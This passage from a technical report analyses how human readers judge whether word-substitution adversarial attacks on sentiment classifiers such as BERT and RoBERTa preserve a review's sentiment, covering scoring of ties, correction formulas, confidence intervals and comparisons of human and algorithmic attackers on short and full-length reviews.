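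Mozes and colleagues averaged each text's ratings on their five-point scale and counted means below 3.0 as negative and above 3.0 as positive. On unaltered reviews, the mean ratings correlated with the dataset labels at 0.89, so the scale measured sentiment. It also records damage that the other formats miss, such as when a review moves from 1.2 to 2.8 and barely stays negative. But the mean can contradict the majority. Ratings of 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5 have a mean of 3.2, which counts as positive even though three of the five readers rated the review negative.

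The midpoint has the same ambiguity as "Cannot tell". *DynaSent* (2020) reports new labels for sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, based on five ratings each. The new labels agreed closely with the old ones for positive and negative sentences, but many sentences previously labelled neutral were now labelled mixed or had no majority label.

Researchers must then decide how to score texts without a clear label. Suppose that of 100 perturbed reviews, readers still see the original sentiment in 70 and the opposite sentiment in 10, and cannot judge the other 20. These invented reviews can have three different match rates:

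| Treatment of the 20 unclear reviews | Calculation | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures to match | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Make readers guess | (70 + 10) / 100 | 80% |
| Drop them | 70 / 80 | 87.5% |

With $m$ matches, $o$ opposite labels and $t$ ties or unclear texts, the three rates are

$$\frac{m}{m+o+t}, \qquad \frac{m+t/2}{m+o+t}, \qquad \frac{m}{m+o}.$$

The third is higher than the first whenever there are both ties and matches, and higher than the second whenever matches outnumber opposite labels. Dropping ties can even favor an attack that makes many reviews impossible to judge. If another attack preserved the sentiment of 40 reviews, reversed it in 5 and made it impossible to judge in 55, its match rate without the unclear texts would be 89%, slightly better than the first attack's.

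Mozes and colleagues excluded 80 texts whose mean rating was exactly 3.0. Their 120 sentiment readers rated 30 texts each, and each text received 3.55 ratings on average, so there were about 1,000 texts and roughly 8% were excluded. The paper does not break down the exclusions by attack, so the effect on any one match rate could be larger or smaller than 8%.

Other studies keep the ties. *BabelSafe* (2026), which had ten annotators judge each text for a safety benchmark, left 5–5 splits in the denominator and did not count them as agreements. Meng and Wattenhofer counted news articles without a majority label as wrong. Their film reviews could not tie, because five readers chose between two labels. An odd number of readers prevents such ties, but a 3–2 split then counts as much as a unanimous vote.

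Dropping unclear texts makes sense when building a dataset. *NEPSEE* (2026), a collection of Nepali sentences with sentiment labels, leaves out 671 sentences for which an annotator chose "don't know", which makes it a cleaner benchmark. In a test of an attack, however, a text may be unclear because the attack damaged it, and the test should detect that damage. It is safest to report all three counts, so that others can calculate whichever rate they prefer.

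### What a fall in the match rate means

Suppose that readers match the original label on 90% of unaltered reviews and 70% of perturbed ones. Readers also make mistakes on reviews whose sentiment has changed, so neither the 30% mismatch rate on perturbed reviews nor the 20% left after subtracting the baseline is the share of reviews whose sentiment the attack changed.

Let $a_0$ be the match rate on originals and $a_1$ the match rate on perturbed reviews. Suppose first that every perturbed review is either intact or completely reversed, and call the reversed share $r$. On an intact review, readers give the original label at the rate $a_0$. A reversed review is just as clear but expresses the opposite opinion, so readers give the original label only when they would otherwise have missed it, at the rate $1-a_0$. Together,

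$$a_1 = (1-r)\,a_0 + r\,(1-a_0) = a_0 - r\,(2a_0-1),$$

and solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{a_0-a_1}{2a_0-1}.$$

With rates of 90% and 70%, this is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. As a check, in 100 reviews, the 75 intact ones produce 67.5 matches and the 25 reversed ones produce 2.5, which adds up to 70, or 70%.

Now suppose that the damaged reviews are unreadable instead of reversed, and that readers guess. Call their share $u$. A guess matches half the time, so

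$$a_1 = (1-u)\,a_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}u \quad\text{and}\quad u = \frac{a_0-a_1}{a_0-0.5}.$$

The same two rates now give 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. The intact half of the reviews produces 45 matches, and lucky guesses on the other half produce 25.

The second answer is always twice the first, because a reversed review lowers the match rate twice as much as an unreadable one. If an attack does both kinds of damage, any shares of reversed reviews $r$ and unreadable reviews $u$ with $r + u/2 = 25\%$ fit the data, for example 10% reversed and 30% unreadable. These cases can't be distinguished by the match rate when readers are forced to choose a sentiment. The difference matters for judging the classifier, because a reversed review still has a correct label and an unreadable one has none.

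The formula for $r$ is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general version, in which the test can have different accuracies for sick and healthy people. Here the reader is the test, a reversed sentiment is the disease, and both accuracies equal $a_0$. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes the judge does better than random guessing, so $a_0$ must be above one half.

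*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when the correction fails. One problem is a small denominator. If $a_0$ is 90%, a one-point error in $a_1$ moves the estimated reversed share by 1.25 points, but if $a_0$ is 60%, the same error moves it by five. Another is using error rates from one group of texts to correct results from a different group. A test of perturbed reviews always does this, because it measures $a_0$ on ordinary English and applies it to altered English. Suppose an attack reverses no review's sentiment but makes the wording so clumsy that readers match on 85% of reviews instead of 90%. The formula would then give a reversed share of 6%.

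### Sampling error

Even a perfectly designed test has a margin of error, because it covers only a sample of the reviews. For a match rate $\hat p$ on $n$ texts, the standard 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

If readers match the original label on 40 of 50 texts, the rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 points either way, from 69% to 91%. An attack that makes readers disagree with the original label on one review in ten could produce this result, and so could one that does so on three in ten. Halving the margin requires four times as many texts, so even with 200 texts it would still be about 5.5 points either way.

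The standard interval works badly for small samples and extreme rates. If all 50 texts match, it shrinks to a single point at 100%, as if the test had proved that the attack never changes the sentiment. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval instead:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

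For 50 matches out of 50 this gives 93% to 100%, and for 40 out of 50 it gives 67% to 89%.

The estimated damage is less certain than either match rate because it combines the errors of both. With 50 different texts in each group and match rates of 90% and 70%, the 20-point drop has a margin of error of about 15 points. The reversed share of 25% could be from roughly 8% to 42%, and the unreadable share of 50% could be from 17% to 83%. A test of this size can show that the attack did some damage, but it can estimate the amount only very roughly.

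Answers about the same review are not independent, since a reversed review will mislead everyone who reads it. If five readers judged each of the same 50 reviews, there would be 250 answers, but putting $n = 250$ into the standard formula would give a margin of 5 points, which is too small. One solution is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data thousands of times to measure how much the result varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it with the Rogan–Gladen correction to comments on scientific papers, and draws whole papers instead of single pairs of comments. In a test of perturbed reviews, each draw should take a review with all its answers, and with its original if readers judged that too.

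### Agreement between readers

Agreement is the share of cases in which two readers give the same text the same label. Some of it is luck, because two people guessing between positive and negative agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two readers agree on 80% of texts and each calls half of them positive, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Fleiss' kappa does the same job for more than two readers.

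Kappa on a five-point scale can be low even when readers largely agree about the sentiment. The two annotators of *NEPSEE* chose the same point for only 49.5% of sentences, and kappa was 0.289. But 95.6% of their labels were at most one step apart, and they gave opposite labels to only 2.4% of sentences. A measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.625. One annotator simply used "neutral" more often, and differences like this matter less if the same people rate both the perturbed and the unaltered reviews.

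Even careful readers will disagree on some reviews, because some reviews are mixed. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) discusses the snippet "light, cute and forgettable", which a human annotator labelled positive and two language models labelled negative, both reasonable answers. Most of the disagreements in that comparison involved texts with both positive and negative points. *Croatian Film Review Dataset (Cro-FiReDa)* (2023) reports 843 sentences without a clear majority, typically ones with conditionals or mixed sentiment. Adding readers would give a more precise measure of such a split but would not resolve it.

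A researcher can avoid this problem by having readers judge the originals first and attacking only those with a clear verdict. This does not hide any damage done by the attack, whereas dropping unclear texts afterwards does. It also brings $a_0$ close to 100%, which makes the correction more stable. However, the results then apply only to clear reviews, and changing a single word may do more harm in a mixed one.

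Agreement between readers can also help distinguish reversed reviews from unreadable ones, which the match rate alone cannot do. Take the match rates of 90% for the originals and 70% for the perturbed reviews again, and assume that readers make mistakes independently. Two readers agree on 82% of the originals, because they either both match or both miss. If the attack reversed 25% of the reviews, they still agree on 82% of the perturbed ones, since a reversed review is as clear as an intact one. If it made 50% unreadable, they agree on only 66%. A fall in agreement therefore points to unreadable texts, even with forced choices. The signal may be weaker in practice, because readers of a garbled review may all base their guess on the same surviving word, such as "boring".

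## How often short reviews keep their sentiment

In the most detailed test on short reviews, Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people to judge texts altered by nine word-level attacks. Readers gave the dataset's label to 88.78% of the unaltered texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. The effect varied widely by attack. Some attacks barely changed the sentiment, while others left readers doing little better than guessing.

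### The nine-attack test

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the attacks with their default settings against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and IMDb and business reviews from Yelp. The attacks produced 25,283 successful adversarial texts, but the test used only texts of at most 50 words. A typical IMDb review is more than four times that limit, so the results apply only to short reviews from each dataset.

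Advertisements on LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels brought in 178 participants, and the other 200 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their English ranged from limited working proficiency to native, but proficiency made no significant difference to the sentiment labels. Native and bilingual readers matched the original label on 70.7% of perturbed texts and the least proficient group on 72.4%, so weak English doesn't explain the disagreements.

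The paper's appendix counts 1,656 answers on perturbed texts. The texts came from a large pool, so a typical one probably had only one or two readers. The match rates are shares of individual answers, so careless answers lower them directly, but they also lower the baseline.

The last two columns of the table show the results of the correction formulas from the previous section, first assuming that all damaged texts had their sentiment reversed and then that all were unreadable.

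| Attack | Answers | Match rate | Reversed, if no text is unreadable | Unreadable, if no text is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 88 | 87.5% | 2% | 3% |
| Kuleshov | 205 | 86.8% | 3% | 5% |
| TextFooler | 192 | 85.9% | 4% | 7% |
| FGA | 101 | 84.2% | 6% | 12% |
| PWWS | 226 | 74.8% | 18% | 36% |
| BERT-Attack | 194 | 71.1% | 23% | 46% |
| PSO | 222 | 63.5% | 33% | 65% |
| BAE | 233 | 55.4% | 43% | 86% |
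| CLARE | 195 | 55.4% | 43% | 86% |
| All nine | 1,656 | 71.86% | 22% | 44% |
| Unaltered texts | | 88.78% | | |

(FGA is a faster version of the Genetic attack. IGA also uses a genetic search, and Kuleshov is a greedy attack named after its first author.)

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants would put 28.14% of the adversarial examples in a different class from the original. That figure includes ordinary disagreement with the dataset, since readers also rejected the labels of 11.22% of the unaltered texts. With that disagreement accounted for, the result could mean that the changes reversed the sentiment of about 22% of the perturbed texts, made 44% unreadable, or did some of each. The sampling error on the 22% is about three percentage points either way.

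The match rates for single attacks are less precise, each with a margin of five to seven points, so the order of the top four means little. None of those four differed significantly from the unaltered texts, but they could still have reversed the sentiment of some reviews. FGA has only 101 answers, and its result is compatible with a reversal in about 15% of its texts. The other five attacks all had significantly lower match rates than the unaltered texts.

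### Which attacks change the sentiment

The three attacks that take substitutes from a masked language model, BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack, are all in the bottom five. TextFooler, FGA and IGA, which replace words with others that have similar vectors, are all in the top four. This is to be expected because a masked language model predicts words that fit the sentence, including words that contradict the original.

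*Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) includes an example from the BAE attack. A reviewer says that a film at its best resembles "a bad high school production" of *Grease*. BAE changed "bad" to "great", and the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive. The changed sentence still reads well, and many readers would probably also judge it positive.

Readers matched the original label more often on BERT-Attack's texts than on BAE's, even though BAE has the stricter sentence-similarity check, with a default threshold of 0.936 compared with BERT-Attack's 0.2. The strictness of the check therefore doesn't explain the ranking. The two attacks differ in other ways too, but the result fits the earlier evidence that sentence similarity hardly distinguishes synonyms from antonyms.

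Another likely factor is how far an attack moves a text past the classifier's decision boundary. Xu and colleagues noticed in TextFooler's output that it changed as few words as possible and left the classifier with nearly equal confidence in the two labels. CLARE instead picks the candidate that leaves the least confidence in the original label. If the classifier works reasonably well, a text that barely crosses the boundary is more likely to keep its sentiment than one that the classifier confidently gives the new label.

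IGA has the highest match rate here, although it changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic" in the example at the start of this report. An attack can clearly reverse the sentiment of one review and still preserve it in most others, so the test needs a random sample rather than a few chosen examples.

For BAE and CLARE, a match rate of 55.4% could mean that readers understood the texts and saw the opposite sentiment in 43% of them, or that they were guessing on 86%. Readers also rated the clarity of each text's meaning from 1 to 4. CLARE's texts averaged 2.88, the second-highest score of the nine attacks, and BAE's averaged 2.64, slightly above the overall average of 2.60. Attacks that preserved sentiment far better had similar clarity scores, so it seems unlikely that 86% of the BAE and CLARE texts were unreadable. These two attacks also had the lowest scores for preserving the original meaning,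 1.7 out of 4. They therefore probably did most of their damage by reversing the sentiment of texts that readers could still understand.

For PSO and PWWS, a larger part of the damage may come from texts in which readers could no longer find a clear opinion. Their clarity scores were 2.34 and 2.26, among the three lowest, compared with an average of 3.44 for unaltered texts.

Kuleshov's texts kept their label almost as often as the unaltered ones, but scored only 2.09 for preserving meaning, which is about average. A review can change in meaning and still have the same verdict, as happened when "dullest" became "neatest" in one review.

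### The share of words replaced

Dyrmishi and colleagues sorted the perturbed texts into eight bands by the share of words replaced, from at most 5% to between 35% and 40%. They chose combinations of attack and band at random so that light and heavy changes would be about equally common, although FGA and IGA never replace more than 20% of the words. Even so, the lightest band received 120 answers and the heaviest 452, and more than half of all answers were about texts with over a quarter of their words replaced.

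The texts in the readers' test may have had more words replaced than is usual for these attacks. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler replaced 16.7% of the words on average when it attacked BERT on Rotten Tomatoes. In the readers' test, 149 of the 192 answers on TextFooler were about texts with more than 20% of the words replaced. If replacing more words does more damage to the sentiment, the test would make the attacks look worse at preserving it than they usually are.

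But Dyrmishi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the share of words replaced and whether readers gave the original label, though larger changes did make texts less clear and more suspicious. So the uneven sampling probably hasn't distorted the match rates much. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a correlation test measures straight-line trends and their threshold for significance was strict (0.01 instead of the usual 0.05).

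Which words change matters more than how many. Replacing "bad" with "great" can reverse a snippet's sentiment, while five decent synonyms may leave it intact. Attacks also stop as soon as the prediction changes, so if one replacement was enough, there is a good chance that it changed the word expressing the verdict. If an attack needed eight, the review may have had several signs of its sentiment, and readers can still use those that remain. These effects could roughly cancel out the added risk of damage from each extra replacement.

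Limiting the share of words replaced, as several attacks do, therefore does little to preserve a review's sentiment, though it may still help keep the text clear.

### Short Yelp reviews and "cheating"

In 2020, Xu and colleagues tested Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks). They attacked a recurrent neural network that classified 96.8% of the reviews correctly. They tried six attacks and had readers judge the three that did best on automatic measures, which were TextFooler, HotFlip and TYC. HotFlip and TYC both use information from inside the classifier. HotFlip calculates which word swap should increase the classifier's error most, and TYC adds noise to the word vectors and then looks for the nearest real words.

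The paper describes two strengths for each attack, one that lowered the classifier's accuracy to around 90% and one that lowered it to around 70%. For each attack and strength, Xu and colleagues drew 50 texts and asked readers three questions:

1. Is the altered text a good paraphrase of the original? (Yes, somewhat, or no.)
2. How natural does it read? (Natural, somewhat natural, or very unnatural.)
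3. What is its sentiment? (Positive, negative, or cannot tell.)

Readers also answered the last two questions about 50 unaltered reviews, and mostly found them natural and consistent with their labels.

TextFooler and HotFlip preserved the sentiment better than TYC, and only TextFooler produced good paraphrases. Xu and colleagues concluded that all three attacks traded some sentiment preservation for success, and that they "in a way 'cheat'" by reversing the review's opinion. They present the results in charts without exact percentages, and with 50 texts per condition the margins of error would be wide anyway. The test is good evidence that some successful attacks reversed the review's sentiment, but it doesn't give a rate precise enough to compare with the 22% from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

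For TextFooler and HotFlip, readers agreed with the original sentiment more often at the stronger setting, where the attacks fooled the classifier on more reviews. This complicates the idea of a trade-off, though it could be chance. It could also be a selection effect, because the weaker setting allowed fewer replacements. At that setting, HotFlip lowered the accuracy to 92.5% by changing one word per review. When an attack can change only one word, its successes should include a high proportion of reviews whose sentiment depended on that word.

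Xu and colleagues observe that restaurant reviews rely on strong words such as "awesome" and "awful", which makes them easy to classify and hard to attack, while film reviews are more descriptive and ambiguous. Changing one word with HotFlip lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points on the short Yelp reviews, but from 78.8% to 30.1% on Rotten Tomatoes. Because attacks expose so few real classifier errors on Yelp, a larger share of the successful ones there should be cases where the change reversed the review's actual sentiment.

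The same team's later paper, *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, describes the problem arising during the development of an attack, a program that learns to rewrite reviews. The program tended to produce texts that the classifier confidently assigned to the opposite class. One remedy was to aim for lower confidence in the wrong label, for example 60% instead of 100%.

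In the paper's development tests, an early version of the program kept the original sentiment in only 12% of texts. Adding the narrow target to the basic program gave 46%, and further safeguards raised the figure to 68%. Most of the other texts had unclear sentiment, and the share with the opposite sentiment never exceeded 10%. Rewriting a whole review is different from replacing words in it, but these results show that an attack can make a review's sentiment unclear without reversing it.

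### A stricter count on SST-2

Asthana and colleagues collected attacks, nearly all designed by other researchers, and asked crowdworkers to rate the sentiment of a sample of the perturbed texts. Five people rated each text on a scale of 1 to 5. Sentiment counted as preserved only if the median rating was above 3 for a positive review or below 3 for a negative one. On SST-2, 50.7% of the perturbed texts met this standard.

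This looks much worse than the 71.86% from Dyrmishi and colleagues, but the answer format could explain a large part of the gap, since a median of exactly 3 counts as a failure here. If all the failures on SST-2 were texts without a clear sentiment, readers forced to choose would guess about half of them correctly, which would raise the match rate to about 75%. If all the failures were clear reversals, the rate would stay near 51%. The 71.86% falls within this range, so the two tests don't contradict each other.

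Asthana and colleagues' collection also differs in its mix of attacks. Several change characters, for example by misspelling words, so the result isn't only about word-level attacks. In the same collection, about 81% of toxic comments kept their label, a much higher share than for the reviews. A toxic comment can probably lose one insult and stay toxic more easily than a one-sentence review can lose its only word of praise and stay positive.

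### Checks by the creators of attacks

Many papers that introduce an attack include a small test with readers. Three that cover short reviews all report a percentage, but the percentages measure different things.

| Check | Texts and readers | What counts as preserved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes | 100 altered texts, two judges | Readers give the original and altered text the same label | 92% |
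| Zhang and colleagues, synonym swaps on SST-2 | 100 attacks, three readers per text | Both texts in a pair are clearly positive or both clearly negative | 85% for original reviews, 71% for altered ones |
| *LBA*, five attacks on Rotten Tomatoes | 50 texts per attack, ten volunteers | Readers give the altered text the original label | 62.8–70.4% |

Jin and colleagues used two university-educated native English speakers as judges, both of whom had passed a trial batch. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer complains about characters in "contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed these phrases to "engineered circumstances" and "fully estranged from reality", and the classifier switched to positive. The review is still plainly a complaint, so the classifier's new label is wrong.

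Their 92% compares readers' labels with each other instead of with the dataset. Since the judges' shuffled texts included both versions of each sentence, a judge could give the same wrong label to both, and this would count as agreement. If readers' mistakes on the two versions were independent, agreement would be lower. With a reader accuracy of $a$ on unaltered texts and an attack that changed no sentiment at all, readers would agree on a share of

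$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

of the pairs. At the 88.78% accuracy that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured, this is only 80%. To reach 92%, readers would need to be right about 96% of the time. The judges were therefore very accurate, or they repeated some of their mistakes, or both. Still, the result leaves little room for frequent reversals. With 100 texts, the 95% interval for the agreement is 85% to 96%.

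Zhang and colleagues instead asked whether a classifier that handles a synonym correctly in one review also does so in similar reviews. Their attack first changes a word or two to create a nearby sentence, which doesn't have to keep the original meaning. It then replaces one word in this sentence with a synonym and checks whether the prediction changes.

One review calls a film "a charming and sometimes affecting journey". Changing "sometimes" to "often" didn't change the classifier's prediction, so the attack changed "affecting" to "painful". After that, the classifier labelled the version with "sometimes" negative and the version with "often" positive. Readers judged only whether changing "sometimes" to "often" altered the sentiment.

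The sentiment stayed the same after this step in 71% of the altered reviews and 85% of the original ones. The 71% is close to the match rate from Dyrmishi and colleagues, but it measures something else. Zhang and colleagues scored strictly, counting a pair as changed even if readers found both texts neutral. Many people would find a "charming and sometimes painful journey" neutral, and the search may well favour such mixed sentences because it looks for ones where a small change has a large effect on the classifier. Some of the 14-point difference could therefore come from ambiguous sentences rather than bad synonyms. The difference has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

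The most recent of the three, *LBA*, reports the least favorable results. All five attacks targeted BERT and had access only to its predicted label, not its confidence. They first replace words at random until the prediction changes, then try to improve the result. At the setting used for the readers' test, the oldest attack, HLA, replaced 27% of the words on average, and its texts had a match rate of 62.8%. The new attack, LBA, replaced 12% and had a match rate of 70.4%. With only 50 texts per attack, this gap of about eight points could easily be due to chance.

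*LBA* has no baseline, so a correction has to borrow one. If we use the 88.78% baseline from Dyrmishi and colleagues and assume that all the damage was reversed sentiment, LBA reversed about 24% of its texts and HLA about 33%. If the ten volunteers would have matched the label of every original, the shares would be 30% and 37%. The paper presents the results as confirmation that LBA preserves the original meaning. For Rotten Tomatoes, it would be safer to say that LBA may preserve sentiment a little better than its rivals do, but still often fails.

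### Why creators' checks look better, and where they agree with independent ones

Dyrmishi and colleagues describe earlier human studies as overly optimistic, and their survey suggests one reason is that most used very few readers. There were two for TextFooler, three each for BAE, BERT-Attack and PSO, five for CLARE and six for PWWS. With so few readers, the result depends heavily on who they are, even if they are careful and well trained. An attack can also look good by luck in a small sample, and papers with good results are probably easier to publish.

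The creators of an attack also choose its settings. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* describes tuning all its attacks to lower success rates than they could reach, so that readers could understand the texts. This is a reasonable way to compare attacks at equal strength, but the text quality measured this way doesn't apply to the higher success rates the attacks can reach.

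The choice of classifier can also make an attack appear to preserve sentiment better. For the readers' test on film reviews, Jin and colleagues attacked a small recurrent network with an accuracy of 80.7%, although they had also attacked BERT, which reached 86.0%. A weaker classifier makes more real errors, so an attack can more easily fool it without changing the sentiment. TextFooler also replaced fewer words in the reviews when attacking the weaker network, 14.9% compared with 16.7% for BERT. The readers' test may therefore have given TextFooler somewhat better results than the same test on BERT would have.

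Finally, measuring agreement between two sets of reader labels, as Jin and colleagues did, makes an attack look better than comparing reader labels with the dataset's if readers repeat their mistakes. Other scoring choices make an attack look worse. *LBA* has no baseline, so ordinary disagreements look like damage, and Zhang and colleagues' scoring rule counts neutral texts as failures. Checks by an attack's creators are therefore not always too favourable.

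TextFooler did about as well in an independent test as in its creators' own. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers matched the original label on 85.9% of its texts, within three points of the baseline, a gap that corresponds to about 4% of texts having their sentiment reversed. Jin and colleagues, who created TextFooler, found 92% agreement. The settings may have differed, since TextAttack's version of TextFooler accepts less similar replacement words than Jin and colleagues did, so the similar results are encouraging but not a strict replication.

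The results in *LBA* are similar to those of the independent tests. Its five attacks had match rates from 62.8% to 70.4%, slightly below the average of 71.86% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found for nine other attacks. Recent attacks on short film reviews evidently still do not reliably preserve sentiment.

Whether an attack's creators tested it with readers is a poor guide to its quality. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, the papers that introduced FGA and IGA included no human evaluation, yet both attacks did well in the independent test. The papers on BAE and CLARE included one, but those attacks did worst.

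## Full-length reviews altered by people and by algorithms

A full film review usually gives several signs of its writer's opinion, so replacing a few words should reverse its sentiment less often than in a one-sentence snippet. The evidence on algorithms mostly fits this expectation. In the most detailed comparison, by Mozes and colleagues, readers still saw the original sentiment in 82–93% of the altered reviews with which four algorithms had fooled a classifier. When people altered the same reviews, readers saw the original sentiment in only 58% of the versions that fooled the classifier, although the people making the changes had been told to preserve the meaning.

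### How people altered the reviews

Mozes and colleagues recruited 43 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and trained them with three tasks. The participants wrote a film review with a given sentiment, then wrote a text meant to mislead the classifier, and then altered existing reviews word by word without having to preserve meaning or grammar. In the fourth task, the actual attack, each participant received four IMDb reviews and tried to change the classifier's prediction by replacing single words while preserving meaning and grammar. Two submissions had technical errors, which left 170 reviews.

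The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and labelled 93.8% of IMDb test reviews correctly. After each submission, participants saw how the classifier's prediction and confidence had changed. The interface also highlighted the words that most influenced the prediction. Participants had to submit at least 15 versions of a review before moving on to the next.

Mozes and colleagues then ran TextFooler, BAE, PSO and a faster version of the Genetic attack on the same 170 reviews, using TextAttack's default settings. For each human attempt, they kept the first version that changed the prediction, or the version that came closest if none did. Separate readers then rated the sentiment of the texts on the five-point scale.

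### What the readers saw

The rating shift in the table is the mean difference between readers' ratings of the original and the perturbed review. The number of queries is an average over successful attacks that kept the sentiment.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Match rate, successful attacks | Match rate, failed attacks | Rating shift, successful attacks | Queries to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
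| People | 48.8% | 58% | 90% | 1.15 | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 100% (one review) | 0.28 | 515 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 98% | 0.33 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 97% | 0.29 | 293 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | no failures | 0.47 | 140,956 |

The 58% for people has a margin of error of about 11 points, because they succeeded on only 83 reviews, but it is still clearly below the figures for all four algorithms. The differences between Genetic, BAE and PSO are small enough to be due to chance.

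The attackers didn't all succeed on the same reviews. TextFooler and PSO fooled the classifier on practically every review, while people, Genetic and BAE each fooled it on fewer than half. People may have succeeded mainly on reviews whose sentiment was easy to change, but this probably isn't the main reason their changes preserved sentiment so rarely, because Genetic and BAE succeeded on even fewer reviews and preserved sentiment far more often.

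For people, Genetic and BAE, the match rate is lower among successful attacks than among failed ones, as the selection effect described earlier would predict. The reported rates imply that readers saw a new sentiment in about 44 of the 170 human attempts, and that the classifier changed its prediction on about 35 of those, or 80%. Among the attempts that kept their sentiment, it changed its prediction on about 38%. (These estimates ignore reviews with tied ratings.)

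BAE's successful and failed attacks both shifted the ratings by an average of 0.29 points, even though the match rate was 82% for the successes and 97% for the failures. The shifts varied much more among the successes, with a standard deviation of 0.88 compared with 0.52 among the failures. BAE therefore seems to have left most reviews about as positive or negative as before and changed a few drastically. People's successful attacks shifted the ratings by an average of 1.15 points, more than a quarter of the scale's range.

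Mozes and colleagues stress how few queries people needed, but their count leaves out the queries used to choose which words to highlight. That step blanks out one word at a time, which takes over 200 queries for an IMDb review of average length. With those included, people would need about as many queries as BAE, though still far fewer than Genetic or PSO.

### The 80 texts with tied ratings

The match rates in the table exclude the 80 texts with a mean rating of exactly 3.0. An exact count for each attack should be possible from the researchers' published data, but the paper has only enough information for a rough estimate.

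If the reported match rates held for all 850 perturbed reviews, about 737 would have kept their sentiment. The paper's later test of naturalness used only reviews that kept their sentiment, and its degrees of freedom imply 675 of them. If nothing else removed reviews from that test, about 70 of the 80 excluded texts were perturbed reviews, or roughly 8% of all perturbed reviews.

If the exclusions were spread evenly and we count them as failures, the match rate falls from 58% to 53% for reviews altered by people, from 93% to 85% for TextFooler, from 86% to 79% for Genetic, and from 82% to 75% for BAE and PSO.

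An even spread is unlikely, though. People moved the ratings furthest, so their reviews probably ended up at the midpoint more often. If 25 of their 83 successes did, their match rate would be about 41%. If instead all 70 excluded reviews came from TextFooler, its rate would fall to about 54%, slightly below the human figure of 58%. That is unlikely, because TextFooler shifted ratings by only 0.28 points on average. The exclusions therefore make all the rates somewhat too high, but they are unlikely to explain why people did worst.

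### Why people so often changed the sentiment

Participants could see the classifier's confidence after every change, but they got no feedback on their other goal, which was to keep the original sentiment clear to readers. Unlike the algorithms, which had imperfect automatic constraints, participants had only their instructions. In a sample screen from the paper, the classifier is 99.76% confident that a review calling a film "dreadful" and "boring" is negative. Someone who has to lower that figure below 50% with single-word changes will be tempted to weaken the criticism.

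The training may have made this worse. In the third task, participants practised on the same interface without having to preserve the meaning, and they changed the prediction 86% of the time. The success rate fell to 49% once they had to preserve the meaning. Some participants may have kept editing as they had in practice. They also had reason to hurry, since the work took 111 minutes on average and the researchers had expected it to take less than an hour.

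The paper also mentions a trial with academic researchers experienced in language processing, who changed the prediction even less often than the crowdworkers did. Perhaps they took the rule more seriously, but this is a guess, because the paper gives no sentiment ratings for their texts.

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, looked at which words people had changed in the reviews that kept their sentiment. They counted how many of these words appeared in a standard list of positive and negative words.

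| Attacker | Replaced words on the list | Substitutes on the list |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| PSO | 21.8% | 20.8% |
| TextFooler | 19.8% | 14.2% |
| Genetic | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| BAE | 16.5% | 4.3% |

People used more sentiment words as substitutes than TextFooler, Genetic and BAE did, and sometimes blatantly reversed the meaning, changing "best" to "worst", "love" to "hate" and "bad" to "great". These examples come from reviews that readers still matched to the original label, and the reviews that changed sentiment probably contain at least as many. Sentiment words can't be the whole explanation, since PSO used them just as often and had a match rate of 82%. PSO made some of the same mistakes, such as changing "positive" to "negative".

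The highlighting seems to have had little influence on the order in which participants replaced words. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin found almost no link between how important a word was to the classifier and how early participants replaced it (a correlation of −0.05). But attempts that replaced more important words succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.26). Since such words often carry the reviewer's opinion, participants who succeeded this way may also have changed the review's sentiment.

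### The "dullest movies" review

The review in which TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" is about 85 words, well below the IMDb average. The writer recommends the film to anyone who has trouble sleeping, calls the electric planes "the only neat thing" about it, promises "some sweet zzzzz s", and ends by going back to a nap.

Mozes and colleagues print all five altered versions:

| Attacker | What replaced "dullest" | Prediction | Mean sentiment rating |
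|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | | negative | 1.9 |
| People | "simplest" | positive | 1.4 |
| TextFooler | "neatest" | positive | 1.0 |
| PSO | "deepest" | positive | 1.0 |
| BAE | "liest" | positive | 1.0 |
| Genetic | nothing ("dullest" stayed) | negative | 1.8 |

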